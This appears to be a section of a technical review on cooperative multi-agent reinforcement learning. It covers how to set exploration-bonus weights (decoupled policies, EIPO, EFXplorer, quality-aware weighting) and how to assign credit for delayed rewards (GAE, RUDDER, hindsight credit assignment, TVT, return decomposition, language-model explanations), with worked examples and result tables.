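*Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2026) measured the effect of bonus strength in a SMAX battle between 27 marines and 30 enemies. Agents with no bonus reached an average return of 0.43. A fixed bonus weight of 0.3 lowered the return to below 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 lowered it almost to zero.

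### Bonuses on tasks that don't need them

Schäfer's master's thesis, *Curiosity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is an early comparison of curiosity bonuses in teams. It tested independent Q-learning and MADDPG with three bonuses (visit counts, ICM and RND). Each agent either computed a bonus from its own observations or received a shared bonus computed from all agents' joint observations. Of the four particle environments used, two were purely cooperative and two included an opponent. The bonus weight was always 5, and each setting had three runs.

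On the four original tasks, where rewards are dense, the bonuses made MADDPG slightly worse in three and hardly affected independent Q-learning. Restricting what the agents could see made training less stable, and the bonuses did not fix this, although Schäfer had expected them to. For MADDPG, the shared bonus was more stable than the individual ones.

When the agents received a reward only once per 25-step episode, MADDPG without a bonus learned nothing useful on any task. With a bonus it learned the intended behaviour on most of them, though it still did worse than MADDPG with the original rewards. The count-based bonus worked best, probably because it faded fastest. Independent Q-learning coped with the rarer rewards about equally well with or without a bonus.

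These results are weaker evidence for exploration than they seem. The single reward was the average of the 25 rewards the agents would otherwise have received, so every episode ended with useful information. The reward came late, but the agents did not have to search for it. Since independent Q-learning managed without the bonus, the bonus may have helped MADDPG more by steadying its training than by helping the agents discover anything. Schäfer also used one weight for every task, so a lower weight might have done less harm on the original tasks.

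### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

One way to make β matter less is not to use the bonus when training the policy that will do the task. CMAE and ICES, from the last two sections, do this with a second set of policies. In an earlier method that Schäfer describes, a central curious agent collects experience, and the ordinary agents learn from that experience using only the extrinsic reward.

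Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, tested how much this helps a single agent. An exploration policy learns from the combined reward and gathers all the data. An exploitation policy learns from the same data, but only from the extrinsic reward. Because the exploitation policy did not choose the actions it learns from, the actor-critic version multiplies each update by a correction:

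ρ = π_exploit(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

If the exploitation policy would take an action 80% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 10% of the time, the update is multiplied by 8. If the exploration policy takes it only 0.1% of the time, the update is multiplied by 800, and one such step can destabilize training.

The experiments used two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent must move right at every row of a grid to reach a reward in the far corner, so exploring also moves it toward the reward. In Hallway, the agent must stop at a goal and stay there, even when unexplored cells lie beyond it. The experiments covered nine bonus weights from 0.01 to 100, with five runs each. On the smallest DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best possible return at almost every weight, while the ordinary algorithms were more sensitive to the weight, especially when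 it was large. In Hallway, none of the algorithms learned much at very small or very large weights. How fast the bonus faded mattered in the same way as its size.

Decoupling widened the range of workable weights more than it improved the best results. On the 20-by-20 DeepSea grid, an ordinary actor-critic agent with a count bonus averaged 0.74 over training, while its decoupled version averaged 0.42. The decoupled Q-learning agent did very well in DeepSea but failed in Hallway. Schäfer and colleagues traced some of the instability to the correction ρ, and found that penalizing differences between the two policies reduced it. In a team the corrections would multiply, so if two agents' actions each had a correction of 8, the joint action would have a correction of 64.

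Schäfer and colleagues also make a good argument against just searching for the best β. Each trial run in such a search is an attempt to solve the task. If a designer tries nine weights and reports only the one that found the reward, the search has done part of the exploring, but the published result doesn't count the training used in the other eight runs.

### Exploring without losing the task

Another approach lets the agent explore freely as long as its task performance does not suffer. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced this for single agents as EIPO, which requires the policy trained on the combined reward to earn as much extrinsic reward as the best possible policy would. The best possible policy is not known in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the extrinsic reward alone and uses it as a stand-in.

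The combined policy learns from (1 + α) rᵉ + rⁱ, so the bonus has an effective weight of 1/(1 + α). At α = 9, for example, the bonus counts for a tenth as much as at α = 0. α starts at zero or above and changes during training. It rises when the combined policy earns less extrinsic reward than the task-only policy. When the combined policy earns more, α falls and the policy explores more. EIPO did as well as RND in Montezuma's Revenge, and as well as PPO without a bonus in James Bond, where RND did much worse. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

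A single α applies to a whole batch of experience, however, so it can't allow a detour at one step and prevent one at the next. Nguyen and Nguyen instead weight the bonus separately in each state, by β(s). A small network learns to raise β(s) where the weighted bonus correlates with the extrinsic return that follows, so it needs some extrinsic return to learn from.

*Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (November 2026) introduced EFXplorer, which extends the constraint to teams and applies it at every step. It compares the agents' new policies with their previous ones instead of with an unknown optimum. Its rule follows from four steps. Let G be the team's gain, its expected extrinsic return under the new policies minus that under the previous ones, and let Xᵢ be the total bonus agent i expects to collect.

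1. The aim is to make the Xᵢ as large as possible while keeping G ≥ 0.
2. Give each agent a number zᵢ, its exploration budget, and look for the largest budgets at which some set of policies satisfies both G ≥ 0 and Xᵢ ≥ zᵢ. This is the same problem, because the largest budget an agent can meet is the largest bonus it can collect.
3. Two numbers are both at least zero exactly when the smaller one is, so the two conditions become one: min{G, Xᵢ − zᵢ} ≥ 0.
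4. Hold the budgets fixed and train the policies to raise this minimum. Then raise the budgets and repeat.

The word "budget" is a little misleading here, since zᵢ is an amount of exploration to reach and not a limit on it.

G describes whole episodes, but a policy update needs a number for each action. A standard identity supplies it. G equals the expected discounted sum of the extrinsic advantages A of the new policies' actions, where the previous policies determine each advantage. If no action has a negative advantage, G can't be negative. This condition is stricter than it has to be, since a good step could make up for a bad one. For the bonus, the algorithm keeps track of the budget still to be met, zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − rₜⁱ)/γ, and defines the surplus S as the bonus that the agent expects from now on minus this remainder. The rule for each agent at each step is then

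min{A, S}

If A is smaller, the agent learns from the task's advantage. If S is smaller, it learns from the advantage of its action in terms of the bonus. For example:

| Task advantage A | Exploration surplus S | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.3 | The task, so the action becomes less likely |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | The bonus |
| −0.2 | −0.6 | The bonus, although the action costs the team |

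The last case shows that the rule doesn't always protect the task. When an agent is far enough behind its budget, curiosity determines the update even for a harmful step. The theory guarantees no loss only if both numbers stay at or above zero throughout, and training can't ensure that. The size of the budget is therefore critical. The surplus is never negative with a budget of zero, so the task almost always determines the update, but a huge budget makes the surplus always very negative, so curiosity does.

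EFXplorer adjusts the budgets from experience. After each round of parallel episodes, it considers only those whose extrinsic return beat a running average, and picks the one in which the agents collected the most total bonus. Each agent's budget then moves part of the way towards the bonus that agent collected in that episode. For example, with an update rate of 0.3, an agent with a budget of 1.0 that collected 2.0 gets a new budget of 1.3. If no episode beat the average, the budgets stay the same.

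### Successor distance

EFXplorer and the method of Oh and colleagues use the same bonus, which measures how long the agent's policy takes to get from one state to another. Let p(y|x) be the discounted share of time that an agent starting in state x spends in state y:

p(y|x) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₖ = y | s₀ = x)

The successor distance from x to y is

d(x, y) = log [ p(y|y) / p(y|x) ]

If a robot always gets from x to y in exactly 10 steps, p(y|x) is γ¹⁰ times p(y|y). At a discount of 0.99, the distance is −10 log 0.99, or 0.10. At 40 steps it is 0.40. If the robot gets there in 10 steps half the time and otherwise never, the distance is 0.10 + log 2, or 0.79. Two cells on either side of a wall can be far apart if the route around it is long, and a one-way door makes the distance longer in one direction than in the other.

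The bonus is the shortest distance to the current state from any state that the agent has already visited in the episode:

rₜⁱ = min over k < t of d(sₖ, sₜ)

The agent earns no bonus for returning to a state within an episode, and the memory is cleared at the start of each episode, as in Never Give Up. Because the memory always contains the agent's previous state, walking far from the start earns little. The bonus is large only when the agent reaches a state that its policy rarely reaches from any of the states in memory.

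In practice, each agent trains a network to tell whether two states come from the same episode or were paired at random, and the distance is derived from that network. The network takes only the agent's own state, such as its position, as input.

### How EFXplorer performed

The experiments covered SMAX, the particle environments (MPE) and VMAS, a physics simulator in which simple robots push, balance and turn objects. Most comparisons used five runs. EFXplorer generally beat MAPPO, independent PPO and three methods that add exploration or diversity.

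In a SMAX scenario with five marines against six, EFXplorer had a normalised return of 0.80 after 20 million steps and won 60% of battles. MAPPO with a fixed weight had a return of about 0.3, whether β was 0.1 or 1. The EFXplorer agents had learned to stay in a group and draw a few enemies forward at a time. In 80% of the steps when they were fighting, at least as many allies were attacking as there were enemies in range, compared with 30% and 22% for the fixed weights.

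In the corridor task, eight agents start in two groups of four at opposite ends of a narrow passage and have to swap sides, though no more than two fit through at once. A fixed bonus weight (β) of 0.1 explored effectively there, while 0.02 and 1 both did worse. The choice of weight mattered less on a chase task and on a task where four robots turn a wheel. With five weights between 0.01 and 1, MAPPO averaged at least 99% of the reference score on both tasks, about the same as EFXplorer. The more complicated EFXplorer learned only slightly faster, and it takes about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO and uses twice the graphics memory.

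Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

- **Budget.** Fixing it at zero stopped exploration and fixing it at its maximum destabilised the team. Judging episodes against the best return so far, instead of a running average, made the budgets grow too slowly.
- **Type of bonus.** Pseudo-counts, RND and an entropy bonus all did worse than successor distance.
- **Whose novelty.** Novelty of each agent's own state beat novelty of the joint state. It also beat novelty of each agent's observation, which includes its moving teammates.

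The advantage of per-agent novelty seems to conflict with the case for joint novelty earlier in this report. This is partly because learning a distance between joint states is much harder than counting joint positions on a small grid. The tasks also differ, since the corridor team already receives rewards that draw each agent to the right place.

EFXplorer also assumes that all agents update at the same time from the same previous policies, and the possible error in its estimate of the team's gain grows with the number of agents. Its tests so far have used only compact state descriptions, not images.

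### Lowering the weight as the team improves

The method that Oh and colleagues published in May 2026 keeps the ordinary sum of extrinsic reward and weighted bonus, but changes the weight during training and gives each agent its own. It comes from the same laboratory as EFXplorer. The weight for the whole team depends on R̄, a running average of the team's return:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · σ(κ(R_target − R̄)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

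The corridor task used β_min = 0.1, β_max = 0.5, κ = 0.01 and R_target = 400, so β is 0.49 at an average return of 0, 0.30 at 400 and 0.11 at 800. Oh and colleagues prove that β settles at a stable value if it responds gently enough to the return. The proof assumes that the team has adapted to each β before the next change, which is doubtful early in training.

The second part divides the exploration among the agents. An agent in open space collects a steady bonus, while the bonus of an agent stuck behind its teammates depends on what they happen to do. The method measures this reliability as the reward signal quality. If μᵢ is the running average of agent i's bonus and vᵢ its variance, then

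qᵢ = μᵢ² / (μᵢ² + vᵢ)

The agent's own weight is

βᵢ = β · hᵢ, where hᵢ = 1 + λ(qᵢ − 0.5), limited to between 0.1 and 2

Suppose λ = 3. An agent whose bonus has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 has a quality of 0.8, so its h is 1.9. An agent whose bonus has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 has a quality of 0.2, so its h is 0.1. The first agent explores 19 times as strongly as the second.

The formula handles rare discoveries poorly. If an agent earns the same bonus on 1 step in 100 and nothing on the rest, its quality is exactly 0.01, and the method cuts its exploration to the minimum. This would happen to an agent that occasionally gets through a locked door.

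The tests covered two particle environments, two SMAX battles and three walking robots whose body parts are separate agents. Each method had ten runs per task. These are the average returns:

| Task | No bonus | Fixed β of 0.1 | Return schedule only | Signal quality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 8 agents | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Tag, 6 agents | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 3,823 | 4,930 |
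| SMAX, 8 against 9 | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| SMAX, 27 against 30 | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,577 | 2,940 |
| Ant carrying a ball, 4 agents | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,342 | 1,846 |
| Half-cheetah, 6 agents | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,589 | 2,870 |

The full method was the only one whose return was the highest, or statistically tied for the highest, on all seven tasks. It clearly beat every alternative only on Tag. A fixed β of 0.1 tied with it on the corridor and in both battles. On the corridor, the full method's advantage was mainly that its returns varied less between runs (±224, compared with ±708 for the fixed β).

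The return schedule's contribution is also less clear. In the two battles, returns stay below 1 and κ is 0.01, so the formula gives an almost constant β, about 0.13 in the smaller battle and 0.40 in the larger. On the corridor, the final return of 190 gives a β of 0.46, close to the ceiling. Oh and colleagues say β had fallen almost to its floor by then, which would be possible only if the schedule used a return on a different scale.

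The method also replaces one setting with ten, six of which vary between tasks. Oh and colleagues chose them from two or three candidates on a single run, and the corridor results were good for any R_target from 200 to 1,000. However, the signal quality part worked only with successor distance. With RND, counts or an entropy bonus, the corridor return fell to between −1,097 and −1,626, because all the agents had nearly the same quality. Those tests used a λ of 1.5 instead of 3, so the results are not strictly comparable.

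### Misleading rewards and missing ones

Most of these tasks give the agents plenty of reward. In the corridor, each agent earns reward at every step for getting closer to its goal and loses 1.5 for a collision. This reward is misleading near the entrance, where agents that head straight for their goals jam the passage. Some must back away first and lose reward by doing so. In tag, the agents receive a reward at every step based on their distance from the prey. These tasks are good tests of whether a bonus can get a team out of a poor habit without destroying what it has learned, but they don't test whether the team can find a reward it has never seen.

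The closest thing to such a test is a VMAS task where four robots push a package too heavy for one robot to move effectively. They earn reward only as the package nears its goal. EFXplorer's normalised return was 0.02 after 3 million steps. It reached 0.76 after 6 million, while a version whose budgets stayed at their starting values reached 0.16.

The two plates, where the reward is zero until the robots succeed, would be harder for EFXplorer. Every extrinsic advantage is zero at first, so the policy of a robot that is meeting its budget doesn't change. The budgets don't rise either, because an episode without a reward can't beat an average return of zero. The robots would explore only if their starting budgets were more than they expected to collect. The return schedule would work better, because with the corridor settings it would hold β at 0.49 until the first reward arrived. Neither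 method would give the robots a bonus for reaching both plates together, because successor distance rewards each robot only for its own position.

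## How can a late reward be traced to earlier actions?

Exploration brings an agent to its first rewards, but the agent improves only if learning strengthens the actions that earned them. When a reward comes late, many actions that made no difference come between those actions and the reward. Standard algorithms give most of the credit to the latest actions, while other methods search the whole episode for the steps that contributed to the reward.

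### Passing credit back step by step

The standard approach is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the algorithm compares the value it predicted with what it now expects. The difference is the TD error, a measure of surprise:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The algorithm then moves V(sₜ) part of the way towards the new estimate. Suppose the two robots meet on their plates at step 100 and the reward arrives at step 140. The first such episode raises only the value of the state just before the reward. The next time the robots pass through that state, the state before it gains value, and so on. It therefore takes about 40 successful episodes for credit to get back to the plates, and more for it to reach its full size. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the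 delay.

Eligibility traces speed this up. The algorithm keeps a number, the trace, for every state. It adds 1 to the trace when the agent visits the state and multiplies the trace by γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When a surprise comes, the value of every state changes in proportion to its trace. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO and MAPPO use, applies the same weights to the advantage of an action:

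Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount of 0.99 and λ = 0.95, both common settings, the weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9405 at each step. This table gives the share of a surprise that reaches an earlier action:

| Steps between action and surprise | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.086 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.37 |

If the critic has learned nothing yet, the decisive step onto the plates gets 0.086 of the reward, and an aimless step just before the reward gets eleven times as much. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticizes these methods for judging an action's relevance only by how close it is in time to the reward. Recent actions often matter more, but that is a rule of thumb, and an agent could learn a better measure.

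At λ = 1 the surprises add up to the actual return minus V(sₜ), which is the Monte Carlo approach that REINFORCE also uses. Without discounting, it counts a late reward in full however long the delay, but it also counts every unrelated reward along the way. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) showed that when unrelated rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy update is inversely proportional to their variance. In one of the paper's tasks that variance was 630, a standard deviation of about 25. If an early action adds 10 to a later reward, it takes about 50 episodes with the action and 50 without it before the difference in average return is twice its standard error. A long episode contains hundreds of actions to test in this way.

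Delay alone can stop a good algorithm from learning well. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) applied soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used single-agent method, to simulated robots learning to move. They gave the accumulated reward only every k steps. The robots learned worse as k increased, although the total reward for any behaviour was the same.

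### Paying for changes in the predicted return

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that made it likely. It works like this:

1. Train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the return of the whole episode at every step from what has happened so far.
2. Pay each step the change in the prediction, ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁.
3. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, pay the difference at the end.
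4. Train the agent on these payments with an ordinary algorithm.

For example, suppose an agent must pick up a key, wander along a corridor and open a door, which gives a reward of 1. Early in training it picks up the key in 40% of episodes. With the key, it manages to open the door half the time, and without the key it never does. The average return is therefore 0.2. Here is one successful episode, without discounting, next to the credit from GAE (with the settings above) when the critic still predicts zero everywhere:

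| Step | Event | Original reward | Predicted return | RUDDER's payment | GAE credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters the first room | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Picks up the key | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 3 to 42 | Wanders | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 rising to 0.88 |
| 43 | Reaches the door | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 44 | Opens the door | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

RUDDER's redistributed rewards add up to 1, the original return. The 0.20 at the start is the same in every episode, so it doesn't affect which actions the agent prefers. An agent that walks past the key loses 0.20, because its predicted return drops to zero. An agent that picks up the key and then gets lost earns 0.30 for the key and loses 0.50 for getting lost, so good moves earn credit even in failed episodes.

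Each episode's total reward is unchanged, so the best policies stay the same. The same cancelling sum makes potential-based shaping safe, but RUDDER learns its predictions from experience and removes the original late reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that with perfect predictions, the expected future redistributed rewards are always zero. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward alone. Their guarantee covers undiscounted returns, because with a discount, a reward counts for more when it moves to an earlier step.

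The predictor also needs information about the other agents. In the two-plate example, a network that sees only one robot's action history can't tell whether the partner is on its plate. A partner wandering at random is there 1 time in 100, so the predicted return would rise by only about 0.01 when the robot lands on its own plate. Nearly all the credit would stay at step 140, when the reward arrives.

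Another danger is what Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If the agent's state includes a "has key" flag, the network can predict the return from the flag at the end of the episode, without using the earlier step where the agent picked up the key. RUDDER therefore feeds the network the differences between successive states. The flag changes only at the pickup, so the network has to store that event in memory to predict the return.

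On three small tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than TD learning, Monte Carlo and reward shaping. In one task, a bomb exploded at the end of the episode. Defusing it early gave a reward of 1,000 half the time, but small immediate rewards encouraged the agent to run away. RUDDER's advantage over TD learning with traces grew exponentially with the delay.

Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. RUDDER ended with a higher score than the PPO baseline in 29 games and a lower one in 23. These are some of the final scores, averaged over three runs:

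| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues singled out the first four as games with delayed rewards. In Bowling, a turn can last more than 200 frames before the score appears, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. Skiing also gives its penalties only at the end, but RUDDER made no difference there. In Hero, Arjona-Medina and colleagues blame false rewards, which appear when the prediction changes for no good reason. The method makes most sense when delay is the main difficulty, since the extra network takes time to learn and its errors become part of the reward.

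### Judging an action by its outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced, works backwards from the outcome. Let h(a|s, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. Dividing by the policy's usual probability for the action shows how relevant the action was:

h(a|s, y) / π(a|s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to reaching y. A ratio above 1 means it made y more likely. The Q-value can then use this ratio to weight every later reward:

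Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · h(a|s, sₖ)/π(a|s) · rₖ ]

Here rₖ is the reward k steps later, in state sₖ. In the key example, the agent picks up the key in 40% of all episodes and in 100% of those where the door opens, so the ratio is 2.5. Multiplying the average return of 0.2 by 2.5 gives 0.5, the correct value of picking up the key. Walking past the key has a ratio of 0 and a value of 0. A left turn in the corridor is as common in successes as in failures, so its ratio is 1 and its advantage is zero. The credit an action receives doesn't depend on the number of steps between the action and the reward. One episode also provides information about every available action, including those the agent didn't take.

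A second version uses the total return Z in place of a later state:

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s, Z)) · Z ]

For a key pickup in a successful episode, the credit is 1 − 0.4/1, or 0.6. Half the pickups succeed, so the average credit is 0.30, the same as the credit RUDDER gives. This version assumes that every action has some chance of leading to every return. Walking past the key breaks that assumption because it never leads to success, so the formula gives it 0 instead of its true advantage of −0.20. Learning would still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

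Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, with 100 runs of each. In the task closest to the present problem, only the first choice mattered, and the states after it looked alike until the last one, which gave a reward or a penalty. TD learning failed because the look-alike states had the same value whichever choice the agent had made. Monte Carlo returns worked, but got worse as random rewards were added along the way. The version based on later states worked best under this noise, while the version based on the return did no better than the baseline because it had to model the noise too. In another task, where the agent couldn't tell which state it had reached, only the version based on the return helped.

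These are proofs of concept, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future work. The ratio is hard to estimate with neural networks. For instance, if an action's usual probability is 0.2 and the network wrongly estimates its hindsight probability as 0.002, the second formula multiplies the return by −99. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses this estimation problem.

### Remembering an event and crediting it

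An agent can remember an event and still fail to learn that causing it was useful. Hung and colleagues used two tasks in a 3D world to test these abilities separately. In the first, the agent began each episode facing a coloured square, spent 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and then chose the matching square from four. An agent with an external memory solved this task, even though its discount factor of 0.96 meant it looked only about 25 steps ahead. It had to remember the colour, but it earned the reward with the short walk at the end.

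In the second task, the agent had to find the square in the first phase. The same agent scored only a little better than chance, because it chose correctly only if it happened to have seen the square. It could remember the square but did not learn to look for it, because at a discount factor of 0.96, a reward 30 seconds (450 steps) away counts for about a hundred-millionth of its size.

Temporal Value Transport (TVT) uses the agent's memory to carry credit back. The agent stores a compressed record of every step and retrieves relevant records when it predicts the value of its current state. When a retrieval at step t′ is strong enough, TVT adds part of the predicted value to the reward of each remembered step t:

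rₜ ← rₜ + α · w[t] · V(sₜ′₊₁)

Here w[t] is how strongly the agent attended to the record of step t, and α was 0.9. Very recent steps get nothing extra, because ordinary discounted returns already credit them. In the key task, at first, the agent picks up the key by chance in a few episodes. To predict its reward at the door, it learns to look up whether it has the key. This look-up sends value back to the pickup, so the agent picks up the key more often.

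With TVT, the agent learned to seek out the coloured square, while all the comparison agents failed. TVT also solved the key task with 30 seconds of apple collecting in the middle, and a five-phase task in which the agent needed a key to see a square and then had to remember the square. Each result comes from five runs. Because TVT adds reward to the task, it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. On ordinary tasks that needed no long-term credit, the agent mostly did as well with TVT as without it, but did slightly worse on one.

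TVT can send value back only after the agent has reached the later event and retrieved the memory. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, instead learned a function c(s) that estimates how much a state will contribute to some later reward. They trained it by regression, so that each reward is explained by the states before it:

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) · Σₖ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ), summing over k < t

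The term b(sₜ) is the part of the reward explained by the current state alone, and the gate g(sₜ), between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter for this reward. The agent then receives c(s) as an extra reward as soon as it enters state s. After training on the key task, c(s) spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero while it collected apples.

In a version of the game Catch, the agent found out only at the end how many of 20 balls it had caught. With synthetic returns it caught all 20, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after more than three times as much training. On Skiing, the method reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57, a successor to Never Give Up. That comparison uses each agent's best run, and Raposo and colleagues report that results varied widely between runs and were sensitive to settings.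 For Skiing they also switched off the game's own reward, so the agent learned entirely from c(s).

### Spreading the return over every step

A much simpler method gives every step in an episode equal credit. Gangwani and colleagues replaced each reward with the average return of all past episodes that included the same action in the same state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But steps end up with different credit once the algorithm averages over many episodes. In the key example, picking up the key averages 0.5, because half of the episodes in which the agent picks it up succeed, and a corridor cell that the agent always crosses averages 0.2.

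Uniform credit requires no extra network. In large tasks where the agent rarely repeats a state exactly, the algorithm labels each step with its episode's return, and the value function does the averaging. Gangwani and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of the episode. SAC alone learned nothing useful, but with uniform credit it learned faster than the alternatives on every task. The method also helped a team of rovers that had to gather at the same point. It spread the reward over time but did not determine how much each rover deserved.

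Another approach learns a reward for each step such that the rewards add up to the return. The reward model r̂ minimises the squared error

(R − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

where R is the return of an episode. The trouble is that one number per episode must determine the rewards of perhaps 1,000 steps. In the key example, r̂ could give 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. That fits every episode perfectly and is no help at all, because it is the original late reward.

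Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, trained a model to predict an episode's return from a random sample of 64 of its 1,000 steps. They summed the rewards predicted for those steps and multiplied the sum by 1,000/64. Sampling saves computation and adds a penalty for predicted rewards that vary a lot within an episode, which rules out solutions that put all the reward on one step. With a sample of one step, the method gives every step equal credit, and with all 1,000 it is the same as the original regression. At 64 steps, the penalty has about 1/68 of the weight it has at one step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the choice of sample size as a trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

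On the same kind of robot tasks, over 30 runs each, the random samples generally gave better results than RUDDER, uniform credit and a version with the penalty removed. But the return in these tasks is a sum of rewards for each step, which the experimenters withheld until the end, so a method that splits the return into a sum is bound to suit them. The results are weaker evidence that the method works on tasks like the key and door, where one event has value only if another follows.

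### Correlation and cause

All these learned models find events that correlate with success but may not have caused it. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that when several states predict the same reward, their regression doesn't determine which gets the credit. If a bell always rings just after the agent picks up the key, c(s) can credit the key, the bell or both.

That confusion is harmless, since the agent can ring the bell only by picking up the key. It matters more when something outside the recorded history affects both the action and the outcome. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that in such a case even the sign of the credit can be impossible to determine. For a concrete version of the proof, suppose a coin toss decides whether a door has a red or a blue lock. The agent always picks the key of the matching colour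 and always succeeds, but the records show only the key and the success. Consider two possible worlds:

- Red keys open both locks, and blue keys open only blue locks. Switching from blue to red raises the chance of success by a half.
- Blue keys open both locks, and red keys open only red locks. Switching from blue to red lowers it by a half.

The records are identical in both worlds, so no method could tell from them which key deserves more credit.

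The reliable way to trace a late reward to an earlier action is to run an experiment. Zhang shows that restoring the same state, trying two actions and comparing the returns gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, provided the two runs otherwise follow the same rules. A simulator that can save its state, like the one Go-Explore used, makes this possible, but repeating the experiment for every step takes a lot of computation.

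When an agent learns by trial and error, its own actions roughly test whether credit was assigned correctly. If false credit makes it repeat a useless action, later episodes will include that action without succeeding more often, and a model that keeps learning can correct the error. This takes extra episodes, and it doesn't work when the agent learns only from old records.

### Explanations in place of closeness in time

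*Explanatory World Models* try to learn from fewer episodes by using what a language model already knows. A model that has read about keys and doors can link the two after one episode, while RUDDER needs enough successes and failures to find the pattern. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) introduced the method in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the record of a finished episode, name the earlier events that contributed to each outcome, and give each event a weight between 0 and 1. A simple program then divides the reward among those events in proportion to their weights. If an event is itself explained by earlier events, the program passes its share back to them, up to a fixed depth.

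One of their examples comes from Crafter, a survival game where the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The game gave its whole reward of 4.00 at the end, for collecting wood (0.5), making a wooden sword (1.5) and collecting stone (2.0). At a depth of one, the reward moves back to those three achievements. At a depth of two, part of it moves further back to the achievements that made them possible, so placing a table and making a pickaxe also get credit. Collecting wood ends up with about 1.6 to 1.8, because the other achievements depend on it. The total stays at 4.00 but, as with RUDDER, discounting gives more weight to the rewards that have moved earlier.

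Corcoll and colleagues compared the method with PPO and with LaRe, which uses a language model to design features for a learned reward. In Crafter, plain PPO stayed close to random play. The new method beat LaRe at every episode length, slightly at 150 steps and by about a factor of two at 1,000. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to make new ones, all three methods solved two-step recipes. On three-step recipes, the new method came close to an ideal version that knew the true recipes, while LaRe barely learned and PPO did little better than random.

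The results on recommending videos and other media are harder to interpret. On recorded video data, the best variant improved the area under the curve, a standard measure of prediction, by 2 percentage points over equal weighting, though LaRe changed the ranking of videos more. In a simulated video app, the average return rose from 3.8 to 13.2, compared with 15.7 for a version given the app's hidden rule for when users leave. But in that test the language model supplied a rule that blocked repetitive recommendations and did not redistribute any reward. On data from a commercial streaming service, training with the method reproduced 3.75 times as many of the logged recommendations as a model without reinforcement learning. That test included no other credit assignment method, and its reward counted the later events that the language model linked to a recommendation.

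An explanation can also be plausible and wrong. Zhang distinguishes how plausible a link sounds from how much an action really contributed, and the language model's explanations are judgements of plausibility. Their quality depends on whether the model recognises what it reads about. When Corcoll and colleagues replaced film titles with anonymous labels, the benefit on a film recommendation task disappeared, and on anonymised video data the method did worse than ordinary per-step rewards. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2025) also uses a language model to judge past actions, and reports large gains over PPO on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions. The two-plate example would be harder if the language model saw only lists of grid coordinates, because it would have no reason to pick out the steps on which both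 robots reached their plates.

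## How can one team reward be divided among agents and time steps?

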